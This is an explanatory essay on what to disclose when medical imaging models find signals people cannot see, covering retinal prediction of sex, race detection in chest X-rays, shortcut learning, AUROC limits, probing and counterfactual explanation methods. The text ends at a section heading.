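# What to disclose when an AI model finds a predictive signal people did not know

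## What it means for a model to find a signal people did not know

A trained neural network can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at the same task, according to evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025).

The network has found a predictive signal in the photograph, which is a pattern in the input that helps to predict an outcome or a trait, whether or not anyone can name it. Researchers have found other such signals, many of them in medical images, and each time someone must decide what to disclose and to whom. The signal may reveal something new about the body, stand in for race or sex and lead to worse care for some patients, or show that the model has an ability its makers did not know they had built. Telling these apart requires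 some understanding of how models learn and what the usual measurements can establish.

### How training produces patterns nobody chose

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Developers train it on labelled examples, such as chest X-rays marked as showing pneumonia or not. A program compares each output with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and goes through the whole collection many times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In the X-ray example, no one tells the network which part of the picture matters.

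Most of the layers in an image network turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called the internal representation. A final layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. The main chest X-ray network examined in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) has 1,024 numbers in its list. None of them is labeled "heart size" or "age", for example, so a person learns nothing directly from reading the list.

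A toy experiment shows why training data alone does not determine what a network learns. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. Three rules fit those pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network used position. It did very well on new pictures made the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around.

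The same problem occurs in hospital data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether a pneumonia detector trained in one hospital system works in another. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network had learned to recognise the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, so recognising the hospital system was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well. The network did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not been trained on.

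The case illustrates three terms that people often confuse. The hospital is a confounder, a factor that is associated with both the signal and the outcome and so creates a misleading association between them. The token is a proxy because it predicts pneumonia only through its association with the hospital. The correlation between the token and pneumonia is a shortcut because the model relied on it instead of the lung evidence it was meant to learn. *SHORTKIT-ML* collects examples of other medical models that relied on chest drains, rulers and the markers that show left and right.

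A metal token in an X-ray is easy to identify as a confounder once someone notices it. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) defines a confounding feature as one that a person would clearly rule out. That definition covers tokens and the make of the X-ray machine, but it doesn't help with a pattern that nobody can see or name. We also can't just require the model to follow human experts' rules, because in medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, the aim may be to do better than people. Some cases are harder to classify. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict, with moderate accuracy, who avoids refried beans from X-rays of their knees. Knees presumably don't show whether someone eats beans. More likely, diet is correlated with other things that do affect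 the image.

### What an AUROC says and leaves out

Studies of such signals usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen person with the trait higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose a model gives three patients with a disease scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy patients scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and the sick patient scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

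AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91 on the paper's data. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a doctor following the new estimates would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

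To act on a score, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. With the five patients above, a threshold of 0.5 misses one sick person and flags one healthy one, while 0.3 catches all three sick people and still flags only one healthy one. The right choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Doctors using ADNEX often choose 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. AUROC doesn't account for the choice of threshold or the harm from each kind of error, and Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful.

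It also does not reflect how common the condition is. For a condition that affects one person in a thousand, even a test that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else raises about 111 false alarms for each case it finds.

A performance figure describes how a model did on a particular set of patients. External validation means testing the model on patients from another place, period or setting, and results can change a great deal. Ben Ahmed and colleagues found that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays were accurate on images from sources they had trained on and poor on images from new ones. External validation matters more than usual for an unexplained signal, because a shortcut would also produce a high score at a single hospital.

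### Four questions about one signal

The statement that a model "detects" a trait can mean any of the following:

1. A model trained to predict the trait can do so.
2. A model trained for some other task encodes the trait, meaning that its internal representation contains information from which one can read the trait out.
3. That other model uses the trait, meaning that its output would change if someone removed or altered the information.
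4. The use harms someone.

Researchers can show that a model has found a signal without knowing what the signal is. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) reports that networks trained to predict patients' race from chest X-rays did so with high accuracy. Body-mass index, an obvious candidate explanation, gave an AUROC of only 0.55 on its own.

The label in such work is nearly always self-reported race. *AI alignment in medical imaging* describes race as a social, political and legal construct. Hospitals record it unevenly, and *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* notes that staff may misclassify patients. A network that predicts the label has therefore found something in the image that correlates with a social category. That could be anatomy, illness, the effects of poverty, or the way a particular clinic takes its images. Ruling out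 body-mass index does not identify the source of the signal or support the idea that race is a biological measurement.

Researchers can test whether a model's internal representation contains information about a given attribute by training a small classifier, called a probe, on that representation. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applied this method to networks that detect disease in chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. The team froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict age, race or sex. The representations contained significant information about all three.

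Much of the information about race is in the X-rays themselves, and almost any processing preserves some of it. Predicting race from a disease network's features therefore does not show that the network learned about race while learning about disease. Glocker and colleagues compared probes on three networks. The probe on their disease network predicted race with an AUROC of about 0.78. A probe on a network trained only on everyday photographs did equally well, and even one on a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75, depending on the racial group.

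A more controlled experiment found the same thing in language models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still identify the tense of new sentences from the simplest of these models with 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was the same for a model trained on mixed tenses. Most of the tense information came from word representations that the researchers had taken from earlier training.

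A model can encode a trait without using it. Glocker and colleagues explain how with coloured shapes. In a numerical version of their example, a network describes each object by two numbers, *x* and *y*. The object is blue if *x* + *y* is positive and orange if it is negative. It is a cross if *x* − *y* is positive and a circle if it is negative. A network that sorts by colour needs both numbers, and anyone who has both can also work out the shape perfectly. But the network's output depends only on the sum, so turning a cross into a circle of the same colour does not change the output.

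Testing whether a model uses a signal requires an intervention. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six general-purpose image models using 230,697 chest X-rays. For each of 24 patient traits, they subtracted the part of the representation that was linearly related to the trait. They then retrained a simple classifier for ten X-ray findings on what was left and measured how far its AUROC fell.

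| Trait | How well a probe reads it (AUROC) | Fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The trait that was easiest to read mattered least. The fall was larger for traits that correlated more strongly with the findings in this group of patients, and heart failure correlates with several of them, such as fluid in the lungs. Kim and colleagues also found that a more flexible probe could still read sex at 0.97 and race at 0.91 after the subtraction. Their result therefore rules out substantial use only by a simple linear classifier, and a product that a company has tuned further might behave differently. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may carry the same information in several places, so an unchanged output in a removal test does not prove that the model wasn't using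 the information.

A model's use of a trait can be medically appropriate rather than harmful, since breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many versions of the same model, varied how much information about a trait each one encoded, and checked whether fairness changed as a result. When the task was to detect enlarged hearts on X-rays, versions that encoded race more strongly had less equal errors across racial groups. The model that detected acne in skin images encoded age strongly and missed acne much more often in older patients, but varying the age information made no systematic difference to fairness, so something else caused the disparity.

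Groups can fare differently even when AUROC is equal. On one of the two datasets that Glocker and colleagues used, a model for identifying normal X-rays had an AUROC of 0.85 for both Black and White patients. With the same threshold for everyone, it wrongly cleared 25% of the Black patients who had something wrong and 19% of the White ones. Most of the difference vanished when the researchers balanced the test set for age and disease rates. This suggests that the difference came from the mix of patients and not from the model's use of race, though a missed illness is equally harmful to the patient either way.

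### Three readings of a new signal

On the optimistic reading, the signal reflects something real about the body that experts had missed, perhaps a new biomarker (a measurable feature that indicates a biological state or disease). Good evidence for this would be that the prediction holds up at hospitals with other machines and other patients, and when researchers match patients on the likely confounders. Finding the feature that carries the signal would be even better, because people could then measure it without the model. A respectable accuracy figure proves little by itself, as the refried beans example shows.

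A signal can also lead to proxy discrimination. The term's legal meanings are contested, but in statistical use it means unequal treatment through a neutral-looking variable that is predictive at least partly because it is linked to a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. Applying the term requires evidence that the signal is used and that some people are treated worse. Proxy discrimination is more plausible if the signal predicts well across the whole population but poorly within any one group, or if decisions change when researchers remove the information about the characteristic. The protected characteristic can also be a proxy for something else, and *Bias in medical AI* notes that racial differences may themselves reflect social deprivation. According to *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, leaving race out of the inputs is a weak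 remedy and can reduce fairness when race is associated with real health differences that the other inputs don't capture. Leaving it out may not be possible with images, which have no separate race field to delete.

The remaining meaning is hidden capability, which is something a model can do that its developers or users have not noticed or been told about. If a probe can recover a trait from the model's internal states, that is strong evidence of hidden capability, whether or not the model's ordinary output depends on the trait. The case is stronger if people cannot do the task. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images and found that the model encoded sex, age and race beyond human level. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes have recovered correct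 answers from the internal states of language models whose written answers were wrong.

A signal can fit more than one description, and which ones fit can change as evidence comes in. If a probe finds that a model sold to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays also encodes the patient's race, the model has a hidden capability. If its pneumonia score depends on that signal in a way that harms some patients, the signal is also a means of proxy discrimination. If someone later traced the signal to a difference in the lungs caused by past exposure to polluted air, it would also be medical knowledge, and the other two descriptions might still hold.

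### Who could tell whom

Disclosure could come from the model itself, its developer, or the hospital or firm that uses it. An X-ray classifier that outputs a single score doesn't reveal which signal it used. A user can ask a language model, but its answer may be inaccurate. The developer has the weights and usually the training data, so it is in the best position to run probes and removal tests. The hospital sees the actual patients and their outcomes, so it can compare error rates between groups at the threshold it has chosen, which the developer may be unable to do.

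Glocker and colleagues say that clinicians, patients, developers, regulators and policy makers all have a stake in what information a model uses. An expert in the field can investigate an unexplained signal, and wants the data, the results at other sites and the list of explanations that have already failed. A regulator needs evidence on use and harm, which an AUROC for predicting race does not provide. The person affected has most reason to hear about a signal that influenced a decision about them or that bears on their own health. A patient waiting for a result would have little practical interest in learning that a model encodes their sex but does not use it. The public has a stake in the capability even where no decision depends on it. For example, someone thinking of donating scans to a research archive might want to know that a network can predict sex and race from them even after the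 archive has removed the names.

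## Sex and blood values from photographs of the eye

Research on heart disease led to the discovery that a neural network can tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph. Doctors estimate the risk of a heart attack from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and blood tests, but the test results are often missing from patients' records. A retinal photograph is quick and cheap to take and shows blood vessels directly, so a team at Google tried to predict the risk factors from the photograph alone. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Some had volunteered for UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the rest had attended clinics that use EyePACS, a US-based service that screens for diabetic eye disease.

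The team tested the networks on 12,026 other UK Biobank participants. The AUROC for sex was 0.97. Age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time. Results were about as good on 999 EyePACS patients, who were mostly Hispanic, whereas the UK Biobank participants were mostly white. But both test groups came from the same two sources as the training photographs, so this was not external validation.

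The networks did much worse on most other traits. The AUROC for smoking was 0.71. For HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, the average error was 1.39 percentage points, against 1.67 for guessing the average for every patient. The predictions accounted for only 9% of the variation in HbA1c between patients. Listing sex, smoking and blood sugar together as things a network can predict from the eye obscures these differences in accuracy.

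A network trained to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years had an AUROC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. However, age alone gave 0.66, and the test group had only 150 events. Since a network can estimate age from the retina, age may account for much of the 0.70. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) examined this problem in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, using retinal images from 3,000 people in Qatar. If a network estimates blood pressure partly through age and sex, some of its output repeats information the clinic already has.

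### Repeating the result elsewhere

More than two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex.

The next year, doctors replicated the result without writing any code. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) gave 173,819 photographs from 84,743 UK Biobank participants to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. The network had an AUROC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of new UK Biobank photographs correctly. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%.

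Of the 252 photographs from Moorfields, an eye hospital, 108 showed damage at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that provides sharp vision. The network was right about 69.4% of those and 85.4% of the others. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea carries part of the signal. The network may also have been less accurate on diseased eyes because it had trained on UK Biobank volunteers, who are mostly healthy. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained and tested on 135,667 photographs from a varied clinical population and still reached an AUROC of only 0.80. This is some evidence that a lack of diseased eyes in training is not the whole explanation.

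Two smaller findings by Korot and colleagues are relevant to disclosure. Their network correctly classified sex in 77% of the 714 photographs that specialists had set aside as too poor to grade, so a poor photograph does not reliably conceal a person's sex. In one test photograph, the person's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the network's output matched the genetic sex. We can't tell from one photograph how often this would happen, but it shows how a model could reveal something that a patient had not told the clinic.

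### From a trained network to measurable features

None of this work identified exactly what differs between male and female retinas. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, developed a four-phase procedure for finding out. They chose sex as a test case because most medical image collections record it, though they expected the result itself to have little clinical use.

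The researchers first trained a network to predict sex, using 3,306 photographs. They kept only healthy eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. Its AUROC was 0.73 on new photographs from Vancouver and 0.66 on new photographs from a public collection. These scores are modest, but an identical network trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance.

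In the second phase, the researchers looked for ideas in pictures of the network's behaviour. Some were heat maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that contribute most to the output. Others came from repeatedly altering a photograph to raise the network's "male" or "female" score. Photographs altered to raise the "male" score gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a more sharply defined optic disc, the bright circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers used these pictures to write 14 hypotheses about features that anyone could measure, such as the number of vessel branches, but did not count the pictures themselves as evidence.

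The third phase tested all 14 on 100 photographs that had played no part in developing the network. Software traced the vessels, and the team outlined the optic disc under an ophthalmologist's supervision. Nine of the measurements differed significantly between the sexes in the expected direction. Testing so many hypotheses on so few photographs is likely to produce false alarms, so in the fourth phase the team repeated the nine tests on 400 more photographs and corrected for the number of tests. Five differences survived:

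| Feature | Male average | Female average | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, where traced vessels meet or end | 349 | 333 | 0.30 |
| Vessel branches | 351 | 335 | 0.27 |
| Brightness of the area round the optic disc (image average = 0.5) | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.24 |
| Total vessel length (software's units) | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.21 |
| Share of the upper outer quarter of the retina covered by vessels | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.19 |

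The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. All five effect sizes are small. If the measurements follow bell curves, an effect size of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen male eye has more nodes than a randomly chosen female eye about 58% of the time.

The differences that the retest confirmed were also smaller than before. The effect size for vessel branches fell from 1.07 in the third phase to 0.27 in the fourth. For the area of the optic disc, it fell from 0.71 to 0.12, and the difference was no longer significant. Such drops are common because chance tends to exaggerate the differences found in a small first sample. If the team had announced its findings after the third phase, four of the nine features would have been unconfirmed and the other five overstated.

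Earlier work started instead from features that clinicians already knew how to measure. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a Japanese group combined such measurements to predict sex and reached an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults. Delavari and colleagues object that the group tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the group found that women's retinas reflect more green and blue light, which fits with the darker area around the optic disc in men.

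The procedure showed that the five features differ between the sexes, but the researchers did not alter them one at a time to see whether the network's output changed. The network may therefore use some of them, all of them, or other features that correlate with them.

### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and had to pick the male. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right and the others 52.0%, no better than chance. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with the right answer given each time. Afterwards the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%. Years of examining retinas gave no advantage.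 (A similar experiment has since taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from a chess program.)

Because AUROC also concerns pairs, these scores can be compared directly with those of the networks:

| Person or network | Photographs used in training | Score for sex |
|---|---|---|
| People before training | none | 0.52 |
| People after training | 50 practice pairs | 0.66 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 3,306 | 0.66–0.73 |
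| Korot and colleagues' network | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Poplin and colleagues' networks | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |

The tests used different photographs, so small differences in scores mean little. People did about as well as the network that had supplied the hypotheses. Delavari and colleagues regard this as consistent with people having learned everything that could be learned from the network. That may be right, but equal scores can come from different features. There was no comparison group that practised without hearing about the features, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

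The gap between people and the largest networks is harder to dismiss. People had covered only about a third of the distance between guessing and 0.97, and the five features could not take them much further. Even if the features were unrelated to each other, the effect sizes above imply that the best combination of them would order about 65% of pairs correctly, and they are obviously related, since a retina with more branches also has more nodes. A developer could truthfully publish the five features, but would also have to say that they leave most of the largest networks' accuracy unexplained.

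More recent research has looked for a medical use for such differences. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* starts from the observation that women tend to be diagnosed with diabetes at an older age than men, and with more severe disease. Signs specific to each sex might allow earlier detection.

### Why a heat map is not an explanation

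Heat maps are among the most common ways to explain an image network. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) describes their main limitation as the difference between "where" and "what". A heat map can show which region the output depends on, but usually not whether the relevant property is the region's size, colour, texture or shape.

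Ophthalmologists who reviewed heat maps for Poplin and colleagues found that the maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. That could mean that men have larger discs, brighter discs, discs with sharper edges, or darker tissue around the disc. Delavari and colleagues tested all four possibilities and found support only for the last. Someone told only that the model relies on the optic disc could not have chosen between them.

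The maps for body-mass index and diastolic blood pressure highlighted the whole photograph evenly or the circular border around it, so they did not locate the signal in any one part of the eye. Poplin and colleagues made their maps with smaller networks, separate from the larger ones that produced the accuracy figures, so the maps may not show how the larger networks made their predictions. More generally, Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* that such methods do not necessarily show accurately how a model computes its output.

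Heat maps are still useful for catching obvious errors. For example, a map centred on a metal token in an X-ray would be a good reason to distrust the model. The 2026 review *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* recommends using them to check that a retinal model depends on plausible structures and not on artefacts.

Another approach, anomaly detection, looks for anything in an image that departs from normal. It needs no labels, so in principle it could find signs that nobody has thought of. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reports that it mostly finds established signs with strong contrast and clear outlines, and has trouble with subtler ones. The differences between male and female retinas are among the subtlest of such signs.

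### How StylEx works

Google's StylEx method tries to show what matters by changing it. It produces counterfactual images, which are generated copies of a real image with one attribute changed, and measures how the model's prediction shifts. Lang and colleagues applied it to eight prediction tasks in four steps:

1. Researchers train a classifier and then freeze it, so that its weights no longer change. They can also use a classifier that already exists.
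2. They train an image generator on the same photographs. One part turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and another part turns the numbers back into a photograph.
3. A program raises and lowers each number in turn and records the effect on the classifier's output. It ranks the numbers by how often they shift the predicted probability by more than 0.15, and discards any that push it in inconsistent directions.
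4. A panel of experts looks at the highest-ranked changes and tries to describe and explain them.

Training reduces the generator's error, or loss. Generators of this kind already have a loss that favours realistic pictures. StylEx adds two more, so that the total is roughly

loss = lack of realism + *a* × (difference between the original and the copy) + *b* × (difference between the classifier's outputs for the two),

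where *a* and *b* set the importance of each addition. The first addition makes the copy resemble the particular photograph. The second is needed because a detail can be tiny and still matter to the classifier. Making an eyelid slightly paler alters very few pixels, so a generator could leave that detail out and still produce a realistic, close copy. If the classifier's output depends on the detail, leaving it out now increases the loss.

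Unlike a probe, StylEx provides evidence that the model uses an attribute, because it alters the image and measures the change in output. It doesn't show that the attribute is causally connected with the disease. Lang and colleagues also report that the generator can produce unrealistic images, and that the experts could not describe some changes they could plainly see in an animation. The method summarises a model's behaviour across many images, and the researchers caution that it may not explain the output for any one patient. A hospital therefore could not rely on it to tell a patient why the model gave them their score.

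One of the eight tasks was predicting sex from retinal photographs. Using StylEx to make the choroid, a layer of blood vessels beneath the retina, more visible raised the predicted probability that the person was male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected that the men and women in the dataset happened to differ in short-sightedness or pigmentation. This feature is not among the five that Delavari and colleagues confirmed, so two careful studies have explained the same ability differently.

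Newer generators can make more detailed counterfactual images. Havaei's *PRISM* describes a 2025 system that edits chest X-rays based on written prompts, for instance to show what a patient's X-ray would look like without a disease. This helps test a suspicion, but unlike StylEx, it requires a person to already have some idea of what to look for, because they must describe the change in words.

### Pale eyelids and eyeliner

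The most instructive StylEx results come from Lang and colleagues, who used ordinary photographs of the front of the eye from about 49,000 patients in a Los Angeles programme that screens for diabetic eye disease. One classifier predicted whether a patient's HbA1c was 9% or higher, which indicates poorly controlled diabetes. Another predicted whether haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was below 11 grams per decilitre, a sign of anaemia.

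StylEx found that a paler eyelid margin raised the predicted probability of high blood sugar. The panel had a plausible explanation for this. The pallor could be a subtle sign of disease in the meibomian glands, which are in the eyelid margin and supply oil to the surface of the eye. Disease of these glands is more common in people with diabetes.

One attribute the classifier associated with low haemoglobin was thicker and denser eyeliner. Women wear more make-up than men on average and tend to have lower haemoglobin, so the classifier had probably learned a proxy for sex, and perhaps for age too. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and found that adding eyeliner made it more likely to predict female. They conclude that this confounding would have to be dealt with before the model is considered for use.

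For both results, the evidence from StylEx is that a change in the picture changed the classifier's output. The first looks like a discovery and the second like a mistake mostly because of what the panel knew about glands and cosmetics. In its notes on pale eyelids, the panel listed medication, irritants, hygiene and make-up as other possible causes. The blood sugar classifier, which produced the first result, was also the weakest of the eight, with an AUROC of 0.70, although the researchers had meant to study classifiers that scored above roughly 0.8. The haemoglobin classifier scored 0.79.

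Further tests could settle both questions. For eyeliner, researchers could check whether it is still associated with low haemoglobin among women of similar age. For pale eyelids, they could photograph patients without make-up at several clinics, have doctors grade the pallor and examine the glands, and check whether pallor is still associated with high blood sugar. Lang and colleagues say that pale eyelids should not serve as a screening test on their own.

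A single model can also combine good and bad evidence. The haemoglobin classifier responded to eyeliner, but also to less prominent blood vessels on the white of the eye, which doctors already associate with anaemia, so it would be wrong to call the whole model either biologically sound or confounded.

Another finding was that a pale ring around the cornea, which becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar. The panel expected the reverse, because HbA1c tends to rise with age. Explaining this required the history of the data as well as the photographs. The programme had probably referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving older patients who were unusually healthy.

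### Would the panel's categories work as a disclosure label?

The panel had nine members: two clinicians, two social scientists, a researcher who studies how people use medical devices, and the AI researchers who had built the system. According to Bennett and colleagues, the clinicians first put each change into plain words and suggested a medical explanation. The social scientists and the device researcher then looked for other explanations, and finally the whole panel tried to agree. For eyeliner, the clinicians first suggested the link between menstruation and anaemia. Later questions included whether the pattern would hold among women only, or among people with darker skin.

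Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a blog post also titled *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, list the four categories that the panel used:

1. A known association.
2. An association "known in the clinical literature" that could warrant further statistical examination.
3. A novel association that warrants further investigation.
4. A strong likelihood of confounding or other bias, with further investigation highly recommended.

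These have some advantages for disclosure. They apply to one attribute at a time, so the haemoglobin model could have one entry for eyeliner and another for blood vessels, and they are short enough for hospital staff to read. They also require someone to consider confounding before announcing a discovery.

The categories overlap, however. The post presents pale eyelids as a possible novel signal, but it also cites earlier research linking gland disease to diabetes, which might put the finding in the second category, and the panel's worry about make-up suggests the fourth. The position of the collarbone in chest X-rays, which StylEx linked to race, would be hard to classify for the same reason. The categories also leave out changes that experts can see but not explain, and the part of a model's accuracy that no identified attribute accounts for, which is most of the accuracy in predicting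 sex from the retina.

A model that relies on a "known association" could still serve some patients worse. An enlarged heart, for example, is a well-understood reason for a classifier to call a chest X-ray abnormal, but the panel noted that heart disease differs sharply between racial groups. The categories also don't cover error rates, or how often an attribute changes a score enough to alter a decision. Three of the four recommend more research, which is useful to a scientist but gives a doctor or patient little to act on.

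It also matters who assigns the category. The six authors on the panel were all Google employees or paid consultants to the company. Their judgements may still be right, and they were frank about the eyeliner, but a company selling the model would have an obvious interest in choosing "novel" over "confounded".

Lang and colleagues suggest recording unexpected associations in model cards, the short documents that developers publish to describe a model's intended use and performance. A card could include a line for the four categories, along with the attribute in plain words, the size of its effect, the patients studied, who made the judgement and when, and what result would change it. For the haemoglobin model, part of the entry might read: "Thicker eyeliner raises the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, probably because it is a proxy for sex. This was found in patients at a diabetic screening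 programme in Los Angeles and has not been tested separately in women. This score should not be used to decide who needs a blood test."

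## Race and insurance from chest X-rays

Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) questioned this because diagnostic networks had been found to be less accurate for some racial groups than for others, even when they received only the X-ray. If networks could detect race in the image, that might partly explain the difference.

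The team used nine collections of scans. The three largest contained chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400), and a collection from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518). Patients had reported their own race, and the team used the labels Black, White and, where there were enough patients, Asian. The researchers left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded that label in different ways, and Native American patients because there were too few. They trained a network on each chest X-ray collection and tested it on new patients from the same collection, then on the other two collections.

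| Type of scan | AUROC for race, same source | AUROC for race, other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | no test |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 | no test |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | no test |

The chest X-ray results from other hospitals rule out a shortcut specific to one hospital, but not one based on practices that many American hospitals share. The researchers trained and tested the mammogram network only on Emory patients, so that result could still depend on a shortcut specific to Emory. The paper's summary nevertheless lists it among the results that held up under external validation.

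An earlier study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2020), found a much weaker signal. Jabbour's team trained networks to predict various patient traits, and Gichoya and colleagues report their AUROC for race as 0.66, from 1,296 X-rays. They suspect the signal was weaker because Jabbour's team trained mostly on other hospitals' images and adjusted only the final layers using their own images. The small sample also left a wide margin of error, from 0.54 to 0.79.

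### The obvious explanations do poorly

To test an explanation, Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from the suspected variable alone, without the image.

| Information used | AUROC for race | AUROC from the images themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.65 | 0.99 |

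They also held some of the variables constant. Among X-rays labelled as showing no disease, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was 0.95, compared with 0.94 for all X-rays. It stayed high within each body-mass index band, age group and sex. Some studies have reported that Black patients have denser bones on average, and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. The researchers therefore capped the brightness of every image at 60% of the maximum and trained new networks. Their AUROC was still about 0.95, although the researchers acknowledge that some bone detail may have remained.

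A network trained on a set in which the racial groups had the same mix of diseases scored only 0.75, which fits less well with the paper's other results. The main text does not discuss this. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding many images, so the smaller training set may account for some of the drop, but disease could also matter more than the other tests suggest.

The table is also limited by what the hospital recorded. The diagnoses were 14 yes-or-no labels, which don't record how severe an illness was or how long it had lasted. Body-mass index does not distinguish fat from muscle. A low AUROC therefore shows that the hospital's record of a variable explains little, but the variable itself might explain more.

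Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, tested two of these variables, sex and age, more severely. They trained a network on CheXpert to separate White patients from all others, then tested it on sets of MIMIC-CXR images with increasingly lopsided mixtures of patients. When every White patient in the test set was a woman and every other patient a man, the AUROC was about 0.87, down from 0.93 at the other end of the scale. Doing the same with age lowered it to 0.85. They conclude that race prediction may work mainly through such confounders, but their numbers support a weaker conclusion. The network made some use of sex and age, but an AUROC of 0.85 on a test set built to make age misleading means it had plenty of other information.

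The confounder explanation fits heart ultrasound better than chest X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but were less accurate for race and did not generalise well to other institutions. The researchers attribute the networks' limited success with race to known confounders. A finding about race in chest X-rays therefore shouldn't be extended to medical images in general.

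### What happens when researchers damage the image

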